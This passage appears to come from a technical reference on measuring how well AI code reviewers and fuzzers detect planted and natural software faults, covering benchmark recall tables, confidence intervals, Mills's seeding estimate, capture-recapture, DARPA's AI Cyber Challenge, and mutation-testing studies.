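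One disagreement concerned a change to curl, a data-transfer program, that left a pointer to memory the program later releases. The model GLM 5.3 identified the pointer but reported a memory leak. Sonnet accepted this as a detection and Opus rejected it. The team agreed with Opus because the actual danger was that the program would use the memory after releasing it. In another curl case, a report described the cause correctly but mislabeled the fault and cited a different place in the code. Opus accepted it, Sonnet didn't, and the team again agreed with Opus.

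These figures are encouraging, though 25 agreements are too few to rule out an error rate of several percent. Both judges are Anthropic models, so they may make some of the same mistakes. In the four cases where the team overruled Opus, it had given too much credit, for example by filling in a missing step in the explanation. Opus also judged its own reviews, but showed little sign of favouring them. Replacing Sonnet with Opus as the judge changed seven verdicts on Opus's reviews, four in its favour and three against.

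The invoice company could use a judge from a different model family and hide from it which version of the reviewer wrote each report. The company should also write down what counts as the right mechanism before seeing any answers. A person can then grade a random sample of the reports, including ones that the judge accepted easily.

### What the scoring rule does to the results

Recall under SecPRBench's mechanism rule ranged from 32.5% to 78.1%. The table also gives recall for the two largest classes of fault, which are memory-safety faults (such as reading memory after releasing it or writing past its end) and logic errors (mistakes in what the program decides or does).

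| Model | All faults | Memory safety | Logic errors | Empty reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 84.0% | 69.8% | 5 |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | 82.4% | 67.4% | 14 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 85.6% | 62.8% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 85.6% | 61.6% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 68.8% | 44.2% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | 69.6% | 43.0% | 41 |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | 68.8% | 44.2% | 42 |
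| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 40.0% | 18.6% | 53 |

The models rarely overlooked the faulty file. In 68% of all misses, the model reported a problem in a file that held the fault but argued for a different mechanism. It reported nothing in most of the others. Combining these counts gives an average for the eight models under three of the scoring rules:

| What counts as a detection | Faulty changes | Repaired companions |
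|---|---|---|
| Any finding | 92% | 81% |
| A finding in the right file | About 88% | 75% |
| The right mechanism | 63% | Not measured |

Under the right-file rule, the average model would appear to find 88% of the faults, assuming that every correct explanation also pointed to the right file. But it would also get credit on three-quarters of the repaired companions, where the fault no longer exists. Without those companions, an evaluator could easily mistake a habit of commenting on risky files for an ability to find faults.

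No repaired companion received a positive verdict under the mechanism rule, but that doesn't mean the models raised no false alarms. Write *M* for "the report describes the recorded fault" and *V* for "the fault is present in this code". The judge's verdict is

detection = *M* and *V*

On a correctly repaired companion, *V* is false, so the verdict is negative even if the model wrongly reports that the fault is still there. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim a false-alarm rate. To measure these false alarms, the invoice company should have its judge answer only *M* on the paired controls.

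Under the mechanism rule, one correct finding is enough for a detection, so a reviewer can also score well by making many guesses. In Anthropic's security program, Opus 5.5 averaged 8.4 findings per change, compared with 2.5 in the general tool. It found more faults overall, but its first finding was right in at most 54.6% of cases in either program. A developer who reads only the first warning might not benefit from the longer reports, so the company should record how many findings accompany each detection.

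#### The logic errors

Averaged over the eight models, recall was 73.1% for memory-safety faults and 51.5% for logic errors. About a third of the logic errors came from Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, the hardest project for the models. Outside V8, every model still did worse on logic errors, by between 4 and 22 percentage points, though some of those differences could be due to chance. A missing ownership check is also a logic error. The invoice application is very different from the systems software in SecPRBench, but the gap is a good reason for the company not to rely on results from memory-safety faults.

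Logic errors also account for 13 of the 23 faults that none of the eight models found. For most of the 23, at least four models did report findings, so the judge's conditions may have been too strict in some cases. Some of the faults may be hard to find. Anthropic's security program found six of the 22 it finished reviewing, but each of those reports contained 14 to 32 findings.

Each model reviewed each change only once, so another run might have found some of the 23 missed faults and failed to find others that the models found the first time. The models also had different amounts of computing time and ran in different programs, which makes small differences between their results hard to interpret.

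### Tests inside a live review process

The company can do all of this in a private copy of its repository, where developers never see the planted code. But it can't learn from a copy whether developers read the reviewer's warnings, or whether they look less carefully when the reviewer gives none. To find out, the company would have to place a few faulty pull requests among the real ones, which makes its developers subjects of the experiment.

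#### Who has to know

In 2021, University of Minnesota researchers and Linux kernel developers had a dispute over research on kernel reviewers who had not consented. The kernel community's *Researcher Guidelines* now require researchers to fully disclose their work to any developer whose behaviour they actively study, and to get that developer's explicit agreement. According to the guidelines, developers have agreed to receive good-faith contributions but not deliberately flawed patches, which waste their time, damage trust and may put users at risk. The community welcomes research on published code, so an evaluator can copy an open-source project and test a model on the copy without involving the project's developers.

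The invoice company should ask its developers for consent before the trial begins. It can tell them that some pull requests over the next two months will contain planted faults, without saying which ones, and explain what it will record and how they can opt out. It should also promise not to use the results to judge individual employees. Knowing about the trial may make the developers more alert, as artificial signals did for Weinberg's radar operators, so their detection rate may be higher than usual.

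A few people, including someone with the authority to stop a release, need the full list of planted faults. They should be available whenever a test is running so that if a developer finds a planted vulnerability and starts an emergency investigation, one of them can end it quickly.

#### Keeping the fault out of the product

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri suggest creating insecure pull requests that nobody merges, but it isn't enough to rely on people to remember not to merge them. A developer who misses the fault may approve the change, and many teams merge approved changes automatically. The company therefore needs a technical block that prevents the merge even if reviewers approve it. The block should act only when someone tries to merge, because a warning on the pull request page would reveal the test.

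Code can reach users without a merge, because some teams automatically run every pull request on a temporary website so that colleagues can try it. If that site had real customer data, a fault planted by leaving out a check would expose it. The company should use invented data there, or turn the site off for pull requests with planted faults. Any planted password or signing key must not work on any real system.

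Other developers or coding agents may also start work from the planted branch or copy a useful function from it. To make this less likely, the company might close each pull request within a day, or as soon as a developer has made a decision on it.

#### Removing it

When a test ends, the company should tell the developers involved which fault it planted and whether they found it. It can then close the pull request, delete the branch and the temporary website, and mark the change as unsafe in case the hosting service keeps a copy. If the reviewer stores past pull requests to learn from them, the company also has to remove the planted one from that store.

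The company can check whether a planted fault has gone by rerunning the attack script that first proved it. Before each release during the trial, and once more after it, the company can run every attack script against the version it is about to ship. If Bob can read Alice's invoice, the release has to wait until someone finds out why. This is a better check than searching the main branch. A search for the original commit would miss copied code, which gets a new commit number, and a search for the planted lines could miss a copy that somebody had edited.

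## Calculating the detection rate and its uncertainty

If a reviewer detected 45 of 50 planted faults, its detection rate would be 90%. Another 50 faults made in the same way would probably give a slightly different rate, so the invoice company also needs to know how far 90% might be from the reviewer's rate over a very large number of such faults.

### An interval for the rate

A 95% confidence interval gives a range for that long-run rate. An experimenter who calculated such intervals for many experiments would find that about 95% of them contained the true rate. For a proportion, the Wilson interval is a good choice. With *n* faults, a detected share *p*, and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

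( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

For 45 faults detected out of 50, this comes to 0.871 ± 0.085, or about 79% to 96%. The simpler formula in many textbooks, *p* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* ), gives 82% to 98%, but it works badly near 100%. For 50 out of 50, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the reviewer would never miss a fault.

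A reviewer that catches all 50 planted faults may still have a miss rate of nearly 6%. If its true miss rate is *m* and the faults are independent, it has a (1 − *m*)⁵⁰ chance of catching them all. That chance is 5% when *m* is 5.8%, which makes 5.8% the upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence. When there are no misses, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of faults, so ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 faults.

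Here are some more invented results:

| Detected | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 78% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |

The sample in the first row is about the size of the smallest categories in the company's specification. If the reviewer finds 14 of 20 path traversals and unsafe deserialisations and 17 of 20 altered invoice totals, the company can't tell which kind the reviewer detects better.

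The company also wants to know whether a new version of the reviewer is an improvement. Suppose the old version finds 140 of the 200 faults and the new one finds 150. The two intervals, 63% to 76% and 69% to 80%, overlap a lot, but both versions reviewed the same faults, so the company can ignore the faults on which they agree. If the new version found 14 faults that the old one missed, and missed 4 that the old one found, they disagreed on 18 faults. A fair coin would split 18 tosses at least that unevenly only about 3% of the time, so the new version is probably better. Statisticians call this calculation an exact McNemar test. If the new version had instead gained 40 faults and lost 30, the totals would be the same, but a fair coin would split 70 tosses at least that unevenly about 28% of the time. The company should therefore keep each version's result for every fault, not just the totals.

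### Faults made from the same template

These calculations all assume that each fault is an independent trial, but planting methods often violate this assumption. Suppose the company creates 200 faults by planting each of 20 mistakes in ten similar handlers. A reviewer that misses a mistake in one handler will probably miss it in some of the other nine, so the 200 results contain less information than results from 200 unrelated faults would.

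Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from each household, and they correct for it with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of faults per template and *ρ* is the correlation between the results for two faults from the same template. The formula comes from the variance of the number of detections among the *m* faults. If the faults are independent and the detection rate is *p*, this variance is *m* × *p*(1 − *p*). Correlation adds *ρ* × *p*(1 − *p*) for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of faults, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

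With ten faults per template and a hypothetical correlation of 0.3 within each template, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 200 faults are then equivalent to about 54 independent trials (200 / 3.7). If the reviewer found 180 of the 200 faults, the interval is about 79% to 96%, compared with 85% to 93% if all 200 were independent.

A correlation of 0.3 isn't extreme. If a reviewer that finds 90% of faults overall misses one, its chance of missing another given fault from the same template is 37% instead of 10%. If the reviewer always found either all ten faults from a template or none of them, the correlation would be 1 and the company would have only 20 effective trials.

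The company can estimate the design effect from its own results. If the detection rate were 90% and the ten faults from each template were independent, the rates for the 20 templates would have a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points. If the actual standard deviation is 18.2 points, the design effect is about (18.2 / 9.5)², or 3.7. An estimate from 20 templates is rough, and it is better to reduce the design effect by writing more templates. At the same correlation, 200 faults from 100 templates would have a design effect of 1.3 and measure the detection rate as precisely as about 154 independent faults.

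Repeated runs are another source of dependence. Running the reviewer five times on each of 200 faults gives 1,000 results, but if the five results for a fault have a correlation of 0.8, they provide about as much information as 238 independent trials. The extra runs show how consistent the reviewer is, but very little about how it handles faults that aren't in the test.

### How many alarms are right

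The earlier example of 10,000 changes showed that a smaller share of alarms are correct when faults are rare. In general, if a share *π* of changes are faulty, the detection rate is *d* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, then

share of alarms that are correct = *πd* / ( *πd* + (1 − *π*)*f* )

The table applies this to a reviewer with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, both invented.

| | Half of changes faulty | One change in 200 faulty |
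|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Faulty changes | 10,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 9,000 | 90 |
| False alarms | 500 | 995 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 95% | 8% |

The reviewer is equally good in both columns. In the second, it reviews so many sound changes that even a 5% false-alarm rate produces eleven false alarms for every correct alarm. A pass is still informative, because a change that the reviewer passes has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of being faulty, compared with 1 in 200 before the review.

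When faults are rare, the false-alarm rate affects the share of alarms that are correct much more than the detection rate does. Raising detection from 90% to 100% would increase that share only from 8.3% to 9.1%. To make half the alarms correct, the reviewer would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.45%.

The company can't establish from its 300 sound changes that a reviewer is that good. Even if the reviewer raised no false alarms, a false-alarm rate of up to 1% would remain plausible. To rule out rates above 0.45%, the company would need about 660 sound changes without a false alarm. If the reviewer flagged 15 of the 300, the false-alarm rate would be 5%, with an interval of 3% to 8%. If one change in 200 were faulty, the share of correct alarms could then be anywhere from 5% to 13%, even before allowing for uncertainty in the detection rate.

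### Mills's estimate

That calculation needs a value for how common faults are, which Mills's method tries to supply. Let *S* be the number of planted ("seeded") faults and *s* the number of those found. Let *N* be the unknown number of natural faults and *x* the number of those found. Then

detection rate on planted faults = *s* / *S*

detection rate on natural faults = *x* / *N*

The experimenter knows *s*, *S* and *x*, but needs one more fact to calculate *N*. The assumption of equal difficulty supplies it, by making the two rates equal apart from chance. Setting *x* / *N* equal to *s* / *S* gives

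*N* = *x* × *S* / *s*

Suppose the company plants 50 faults and the reviewer finds 40 of them, along with 12 natural ones. The formula gives 12 × 50 / 40 = 15 natural faults, so three remain unfound.

Now suppose the reviewer detects natural faults at half the rate of planted ones, 40% instead of 80%. The 12 natural faults it found then imply a total of 12 / 0.4 = 30. This doubles the estimated total and raises the number still in the code from 3 to 18. In general, if the natural rate is *k* times the planted rate, the estimate becomes *xS* / (*ks*). The experiment's counts can't determine *k*, so estimating *k* takes separate evidence about how the two kinds of fault compare.

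Chance adds further uncertainty. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, show how to obtain correct confidence limits for Mills's method. One way to calculate limits for the invented counts is to take each possible total of natural faults and find the probability that random discovery would split the 52 finds between planted and natural faults at least as unevenly as observed. Keeping the totals for which this probability is at least 2.5% in each direction gives a range of 12 to 22. So even if planted and natural faults are equally easy to find, the code could contain anywhere from zero to ten undiscovered natural faults.

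The formula also requires someone to confirm that the natural finds are real faults. If four of the 12 were false alarms, the estimate would fall from 15 to 10. Duplicates also inflate the estimate, because a fault reported three times is counted as three faults, which makes the code look worse than it is.

### Using the overlap between two reviewers

An experimenter can make a similar estimate without planting faults by having two reviewers search the same code separately and comparing their lists. Biologists call this *capture-recapture*, and the chub estimate was an example. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report by the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, credits M. Hyman with proposing it for software as an alternative to Mills's method.

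Suppose reviewer A finds 30 natural faults, reviewer B finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. B found 18 of A's 30, or 60%. If B also found 60% of all the faults, the total is 24 / 0.6 = 40. As a formula,

total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

The two reviewers found 36 different faults between them, so an estimated four remain. Mills's formula is the same calculation with the planted faults in place of A's list. In the earlier example, 50 faults were planted, and the reviewer found 52 faults, 40 of which were planted. The estimated total is 50 × 52 / 40 = 65, and subtracting the 50 planted faults leaves 15 that were not planted.

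The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. In one of the Air Force report's examples, two debuggers each find 25 errors, with four in common. The formula gives an estimate of 156 errors, with a 90% confidence interval of 88 to 328. With seven in common, the estimate falls to 89 and the interval narrows to 62 to 148. The formula also tends to overestimate when the overlap is small, so the report gives an adjusted version that adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result. For an overlap of four, the adjusted estimate is 134.

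Capture-recapture uses only natural faults, so it doesn't depend on whether planted faults resemble natural ones. It does assume that the two reviewers' finds are independent, meaning that B is as likely to find a fault that A missed as one that A found. This is often false because some faults are easier for everyone to find. For example, code might have 20 obvious faults, each of which either reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 subtle ones with a 10% chance. On average, each reviewer would find 20 faults, and 16.4 would be on both lists. The estimated total would be 20 × 20 / 16.4, or about 24, when the code actually has 40 faults.

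Separating faults by difficulty improves the estimate, but only at difficulty levels where enough faults are found. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* gives the example of a hypothetical program with 1,200 easy errors, 600 medium ones and 200 hard ones. One debugger finds 400, 60 and 40 of them, and the other finds 480, 100 and none. The separate estimates for easy and medium errors are exactly right, while pooling all the errors gives an estimate of about 1,706 instead of 2,000. The hard errors can't be estimated separately because the second debugger finds none.

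Differences in technique have the opposite effect. If one reviewer concentrates on permission checks and the other on database queries, their lists will overlap less than independent lists would, and the estimate will be too high.

The overlap between GPT-6 sol and GPT-5.6 sol would make the estimate of total faults far too low. Of SecPRBench's 265 recorded faults, GPT-6 sol found 202 and GPT-5.6 sol found 148, with 144 found by both. The estimate from those two lists alone would be 202 × 148 / 144, or about 208. The models found 206 different faults between them, so the estimate implies that they missed about two, when they actually missed 59.

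### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, to build AI systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched real open-source projects into which the organisers had planted vulnerabilities. The systems could also report vulnerabilities that occurred naturally. A system earned credit for a discovery only if it submitted an input that made the program fail, such as by crashing.

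DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%), and 18 natural ones, in 54 million lines of code. At the award ceremony, the programme's manager, Carney, had given the result as 54 of 70 (77%) in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. DARPA later corrected the number planted, the one figure experimenters in such a test are supposed to know for certain, from 70 to 63. The correction raised the detection rate by nine percentage points, although the number found stayed at 54.

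The Wilson interval for 54 of 63 is 75% to 92%, but that is probably too narrow because some of the planted vulnerabilities were closely related. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the competition by a group that includes some of its organisers and finalists, describes five buffer overflows in a single function of a program called shadowsocks. All five repeated the same mistake on different lines, and some systems treated them as a single bug.

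The 86% is also a joint result for all seven teams, counting a vulnerability as found if any one system found it. The winner, Team Atlanta, had 43 correct proofs, so its own detection rate was at most 68%, even if every proof was for a planted vulnerability. DARPA compares the 86% with the 37% that teams found in the 2024 semifinal, but the two rounds used different vulnerabilities. The increase is too large to attribute to chance (the semifinal's 22 of 59 has an interval of 26% to 50%), though it could reflect easier faults as well as better systems. The finalists also had more freedom in how they ran their systems.

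Putting DARPA's counts into Mills's formula gives

18 × 63 / 54 = 21

(This arithmetic is this reference's, not DARPA's.) Taken literally, the result means that the projects contained 21 natural vulnerabilities and only three went undetected. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, which is more than that total. With their count, the formula gives a total of about 29, with four undetected.

The formula's estimate of three or four undiscovered vulnerabilities in 54 million lines of code is implausibly low. The curl maintainer's post *AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025) mentions that a security tool had recently reported over 600 potential issues in curl alone, which was one of the projects in the final. Some of those reports were wrong, and many of the rest may not have been vulnerabilities, but the formula's estimate covers all the projects together.

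#### Where the estimate goes wrong

The main problem is that planted faults may not be as hard to detect as real ones. The curl maintainer looked at the faults the organisers had planted in his project and thought the ones he saw were straightforward and not well hidden, though he hadn't looked closely at the other projects. The organisers had added handlers for made-up protocols, one named "totallyfineprotocl", and put crude null-pointer faults in them. Elsewhere, they had added code that copied a header of any length into a 64-byte buffer.

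According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers planted mostly easy faults in shadowsocks, ones that a fuzzer could find, to test how well the systems repaired faults and recognised duplicates. Across the competition, basic techniques could handle roughly half of the planted faults.

Natural vulnerabilities in the same projects were probably harder to find than the planted ones. The competition drew its projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, although the organisers helped to add some projects that it didn't yet cover. Developers of projects that had been on the service for years had already had the chance to repair most of the faults a fuzzer could find easily, whereas the planted faults were new.

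The systems also had more help with the planted faults. The organisers put 30 of the 63 inside code changes that they gave to the teams, and these changes were only 163 to 1,407 lines long. A natural vulnerability could be anywhere in a project of several million lines. The hints seem to have helped, since 15 of the 22 vulnerabilities that the teams' systems found but ordinary parallel fuzzing missed were in these changes.

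If natural vulnerabilities were a tenth as likely to be found as planted ones, the formula with DARPA's counts would give 210 instead of 21. If they were a hundredth as likely, it would give 2,100. The competition's totals can't be used to determine which of these figures is right.

The division into planted and natural vulnerabilities is also inexact, because Zhang and colleagues say that a small number of the 63 were genuine, previously unknown vulnerabilities that the organisers came across while preparing the competition. Every vulnerability in the set could be triggered by an input through the test programs supplied with each project. At best, the formula would therefore estimate how many natural vulnerabilities were detectable in that way, which would exclude a missing permission check that never causes a crash.

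#### Results from one team

One team's results provide another check on Mills's formula. One finalist reports in FuzzingBrain's *Our Key Achievements* that it found 28 vulnerabilities, six of them natural. If the other 22 were planted, the formula estimates 6 × 63 / 22, or about 17 natural vulnerabilities in total. The teams together had found at least 18, or 25 by the later count. Chance could easily explain the gap, since a system that detects 22 of 63 planted vulnerabilities would be expected to find about nine of the 25 natural ones, and this one found six. But the formula can give a poor estimate when it relies on so few natural finds.

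FuzzingBrain also reports that other teams found four of its six natural vulnerabilities. If the teams found 25 altogether, as in the later count, the other teams must have found 23, so the capture-recapture estimate of the total is 6 × 23 / 4, or about 35. With DARPA's count of 18, the estimate is 24.

These figures are close to the ones from Mills's formula, but their agreement is no reason to trust either. All seven systems ran fuzzers in parallel, and most used language models from the same few companies, so they probably tended to find the same easy vulnerabilities and miss the same hard ones. The systems also reached the code through the same test programs. If no input to those programs could trigger a vulnerability, every team would have missed it, and neither the planted faults nor the overlap between teams would have revealed it.

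## Planted and natural faults compared by running the code

DARPA's totals don't give *k*, the detection rate on natural faults divided by the rate on planted ones. To estimate it, an experimenter has to test the same monitor on both kinds of fault. Most researchers who have tried this used test suites or fuzzers, because a computer can count failed tests and crashes without anyone interpreting a report.

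### How the two kinds can differ

Planted and natural faults can differ in at least six ways:

- Size and spread of the edit. A mutation tool changes one operator or statement, but a developer's mistake may run through several files.
- Adding something wrong or leaving out something required. LAVA adds a bad memory access, whereas a developer who forgets an ownership check adds nothing.
- Rarity of the trigger. The experimenter or her tool decides what sets off a planted fault. A natural fault's trigger depends on the mistake and the code around it.
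- Position in the program. LAVA can plant faults only along a path that the program took on a sample input, but developers make mistakes everywhere.
- Mix of kinds. Planting tools make the kinds they have rules for.
- What the fault has survived. Natural faults in released code are the ones that review and testing missed. A planted fault may have faced only the experimenter's own checks.

Some of these differences matter only to monitors that read code. A test that requests someone else's invoice gets the same response whether a developer deleted the ownership check or never wrote it. The size of the edit may not matter much to a test either. Offutt and Hayes (1995), in *A Semantic Model of Program Faults*, distinguish a fault's *syntactic size*, the fewest statements or tokens that someone must change to correct the program, from its *semantic size*, the share of inputs on which the program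 gives the wrong output. If *D* is the set of possible inputs, *P*(*x*) the program's output on input *x*, and *S*(*x*) the correct output, then

semantic size = (number of *x* in *D* with *P*(*x*) ≠ *S*(*x*)) / (number of inputs in *D*)

The size of the correction a fault needs can be very different from the share of inputs for which the fault produces a wrong result. A minus sign in place of a plus sign is a one-character fault, but in a loop that updates every element of a list, it makes the result wrong for every input. A program that computes the mean of a list instead of the median needs a larger correction, yet it gives the right answer for many lists.

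A fault of semantic size *q* has a 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ chance of making at least one of *n* random tests fail. With 100 tests, that chance is almost 100% for a fault that affects 10% of inputs, 63% for one that affects 1%, and 10% for one that affects 0.1%.

Offutt and Hayes suggest calling a set of planted faults realistic if its semantic sizes are distributed like those of natural faults. They estimated the sizes for mutants of ten small programs by counting how many of 500 random tests per program detected each mutant. Mutants from a set of five rules that earlier work had found sufficient failed 31.6% of the tests on average, and mutants from the other rules failed 39.9%. A developer would probably notice a fault that gives wrong output for a third of all inputs before showing anyone the code.

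This measure can be misleading for vulnerabilities. Ideally, Offutt and Hayes would weight each input by how often users supply it. The missing ownership check would then count as a tiny fault, because customers rarely request each other's invoices, even though an attacker would request mostly those.

### Seeded errors in 17 Pascal programs

Knight and Ammann (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*, compared seeded errors with errors that programmers had made by accident. They used 17 independently written Pascal programs that did the same job. According to the summary in *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, they produced 408 versions, each with one seeded error, and used the mean time to failure to measure how hard each error was to find. On random inputs, a program with a fault of semantic size *q*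 runs 1/*q* times on average before it fails, so mean time to failure is closely related to semantic size.

The seeded errors and the programs' own errors both varied enormously in difficulty. According to the summary, this supports the assumption that the two kinds are about equally hard to find. But both kinds could vary this much even if most seeded errors were easy to find and most natural ones were hard, and Mills's formula would then give a badly wrong answer.

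The experiment shows that simple seeding methods can produce very difficult faults. An experimenter who knows how difficult natural faults are can plant many more faults than she needs, measure the difficulty of each, and keep a selection with a similar spread.

### Mutants and test suites

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared mutants with real faults in Space, a C program of about 5,900 lines from the European Space Agency. Space came with 38 faults corrected during testing and operation, and a pool of 13,585 test cases. The team made mutants by changing constants and operators, negating conditions and deleting statements. Of the 11,379 mutants that compiled, they ran every tenth one and discarded those that no test in the pool detected. They then drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests each and calculated the share of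 mutants and the share of real faults that each suite detected.

On average, a suite detected 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real faults, which makes *k* about 1.03. These averages are very close for such simple edits, although they come from one program. Results for individual suites differed more, ranging from 65% to 82% for mutants and from 53% to 97% for real faults. Some of the wider range for real faults arises because there were only 38 of them, so each one changes a suite's score by 2.6 percentage points. Even with similar averages, the suite that detects the most mutants may not detect the most real faults.

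Andrews and colleagues also examined seven smaller programs, known as the Siemens suite, in which ten people had planted faults by hand and tried to make them realistic. In these programs, the mutants were much easier to detect than the hand-planted faults, with average detection rates of 90% to 99% for mutants and 63% to 93% for hand-planted faults. The programs had no real faults for comparison, so the team argued indirectly that the hand-planted faults were unusually hard to detect. An average test case detected 14% of the real faults in Space but only 3.5% of the hand-planted faults in the Siemens programs. Better tests for Space are an unlikely explanation, because they should also have made Space's mutants easier to detect than the Siemens mutants, and Space's mutants were generally harder to detect.

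The creators of the Siemens suite filtered their faults, discarding about 38% of the original candidates because 350 or more test cases detected them and another 18% because they were too hard to detect. Andrews and colleagues warn against faults selected by people, but this filtering may have mattered more than whether people wrote the faults. The team points out that an experimenter could make a set of mutants harder to detect in the same way, by removing those that many tests detect.

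The average semantic size alone isn't enough to predict how many faults a test suite will find. If every real fault in Space had made exactly 14% of the tests fail, suites of 100 tests would have found practically all of them. The suites found only 77%, so some faults must have made very few tests fail.

#### Does a better mutant score mean a better test suite?

Just and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, examined faults that developers had fixed in open-source Java programs. Test suites that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after the team controlled for how much of the code each suite ran. But some real faults had no matching mutant. Developers had fixed many of these by rewriting a flawed algorithm and others by deleting code. A tool that changes one operator at a time is unlikely to reproduce either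 kind of fault.

Papadakis and colleagues (2018) objected in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* that the number of tests in a suite can produce much of this correlation. If an experimenter compares suites of 10, 100 and 1,000 tests, the larger suites will find more mutants and more real faults because they try more inputs. The two scores will rise together even if the mutant score is useless for choosing between suites of the same size. When Papadakis and colleagues controlled for suite size, the correlation was weak. But the suites with the highest mutant scores still found more real faults than random suites of the same size, so mutants remain useful for deciding which tests to add.

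Newer mutation tools imitate real bugs better than the older ones do. Wang and colleagues calculated how many of each tool's mutants were coupled to a real bug, meaning roughly that the mutant and the bug cause similar test failures:

| Mutation tool | Method | Mutants coupled to a real bug |
|---|---|---|
| PIT | Fixed rules | 23.5% |
| Major | Fixed rules | 38.9% |
| µBERT | Small code model | 47.3% |
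| LLMut with DeepSeek | Large language model | 50.8% |
| LLMorpheus with DeepSeek | Large language model | 52.0% |

Nearly half of the mutants from PIT and Major went undetected, which helps to explain the two tools' low coupling rates. A coupling rate is the share of a tool's mutants that are coupled to real bugs, so a tool could score 52% by imitating the same few bugs many times and never producing a mutant that resembles the others.

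### Mutants that imitate vulnerabilities

Vulnerabilities are a harder test for mutation, because a mutant has to recreate a particular security failure. In *Vulnerability Mimicking Mutants* (2023), Garg and colleagues measured how many known vulnerabilities mutants can imitate. They started with repaired Java code from Vul4J, a collection of real vulnerabilities, each with at least one test that fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the repaired one. They used µBERT to alter the repaired code, and counted a mutant as imitating the vulnerability if it failed the same tests as the vulnerable version.

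One match comes from a function that inserts a value into a web address. The repair checks whether the finished address contains a path that leads outside the permitted folder. The mutant keeps the check but applies it to the wrong variable:

```java
if (PATH_TRAVERSAL.matcher(newRelativeUrl).matches())   // repaired
if (PATH_TRAVERSAL.matcher(name).matches())             // mutant
```

The attacker controls the value that goes into the address, not `name`, so the check no longer stops the attack.

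Such matches are rare. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg and Degiovanni, 2025) reused mutants from later work by the same group, in which about 4% of the candidates had failed the same tests as the real vulnerability with identical error messages. The experiment used 41 mutants, which imitated 15 of the 27 Vul4J vulnerabilities that can currently be reproduced, and the other 12 had no matching mutant.

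The 4% figure is not a detection rate, and a mutant that doesn't match a particular vulnerability might still contain another security fault. But an experiment that treated unfiltered mutants as vulnerabilities would mostly test something other than vulnerability detection. An experimenter who has a repaired vulnerability and its test can filter the mutants as Garg's group did. The selection will still be uneven, because 28 of the 41 matches imitate only four vulnerabilities.

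Faults that fail the same tests can still differ in how hard they are to repair. Garg and Degiovanni asked 14 language models to repair the vulnerable functions and checked the repairs by running the tests. Between them, the models repaired 8 of the 15 real vulnerabilities (53%) but only 10 of the 41 mutants (24%), and every model had a higher success rate on the real ones. Part of the gap comes from the uneven selection, since 17 of the mutants imitate two vulnerabilities and no model repaired any of the 17. The models may also have seen the published repairs of the real vulnerabilities in training.

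### Fuzzers on planted and natural bugs

The largest comparison for fuzzers is *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, by Bundt, Fasano and colleagues. They ran eight fuzzers on the four LAVA-M programs and 16 programs from the Rode0day contest. Most of the contest's bugs came from various versions of LAVA, but people had planted a few by hand. The eight experiments varied settings such as the running time (from one day to 28), the number of processors, and whether the fuzzers had access to the source code, and used 733,000 hours of processor time in total.

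The older LAVA-M bugs were easy to find. Three of the fuzzers, Angora, Eclipser and AFL, found most of them within two hours. The contest's bugs took longer, but even in its harder programs the typical median time was about three hours.

#### None of the 50 known natural bugs

Three of the contest programs also contained at least 50 publicly reported natural bugs. The table shows what the fuzzers found in those programs across all experiments.

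| Program | Planted bugs | Planted bugs found | Known natural bugs | Natural bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| file | 72 | 72 | 4 | 0 |
| sqlite | 56 | 24 | 18 | 0 |
| tcpdump | 76 | 59 | 28 | 0 |
| Total | 204 | 155 (76%) | 50 | 0 |

At face value, these results make *k* zero, but the experiments could not have detected many of the natural bugs. Most of these bugs corrupt memory without crashing the program, so a fuzzer detects them only with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it misuses memory. The experiments ran without it because LAVA's bugs cause crashes on their own. The team also examined 17 natural bugs in tcpdump, a program that analyses network traffic, and found that all of them need different command-line options from the ones used in the contest, so no input could have triggered them.

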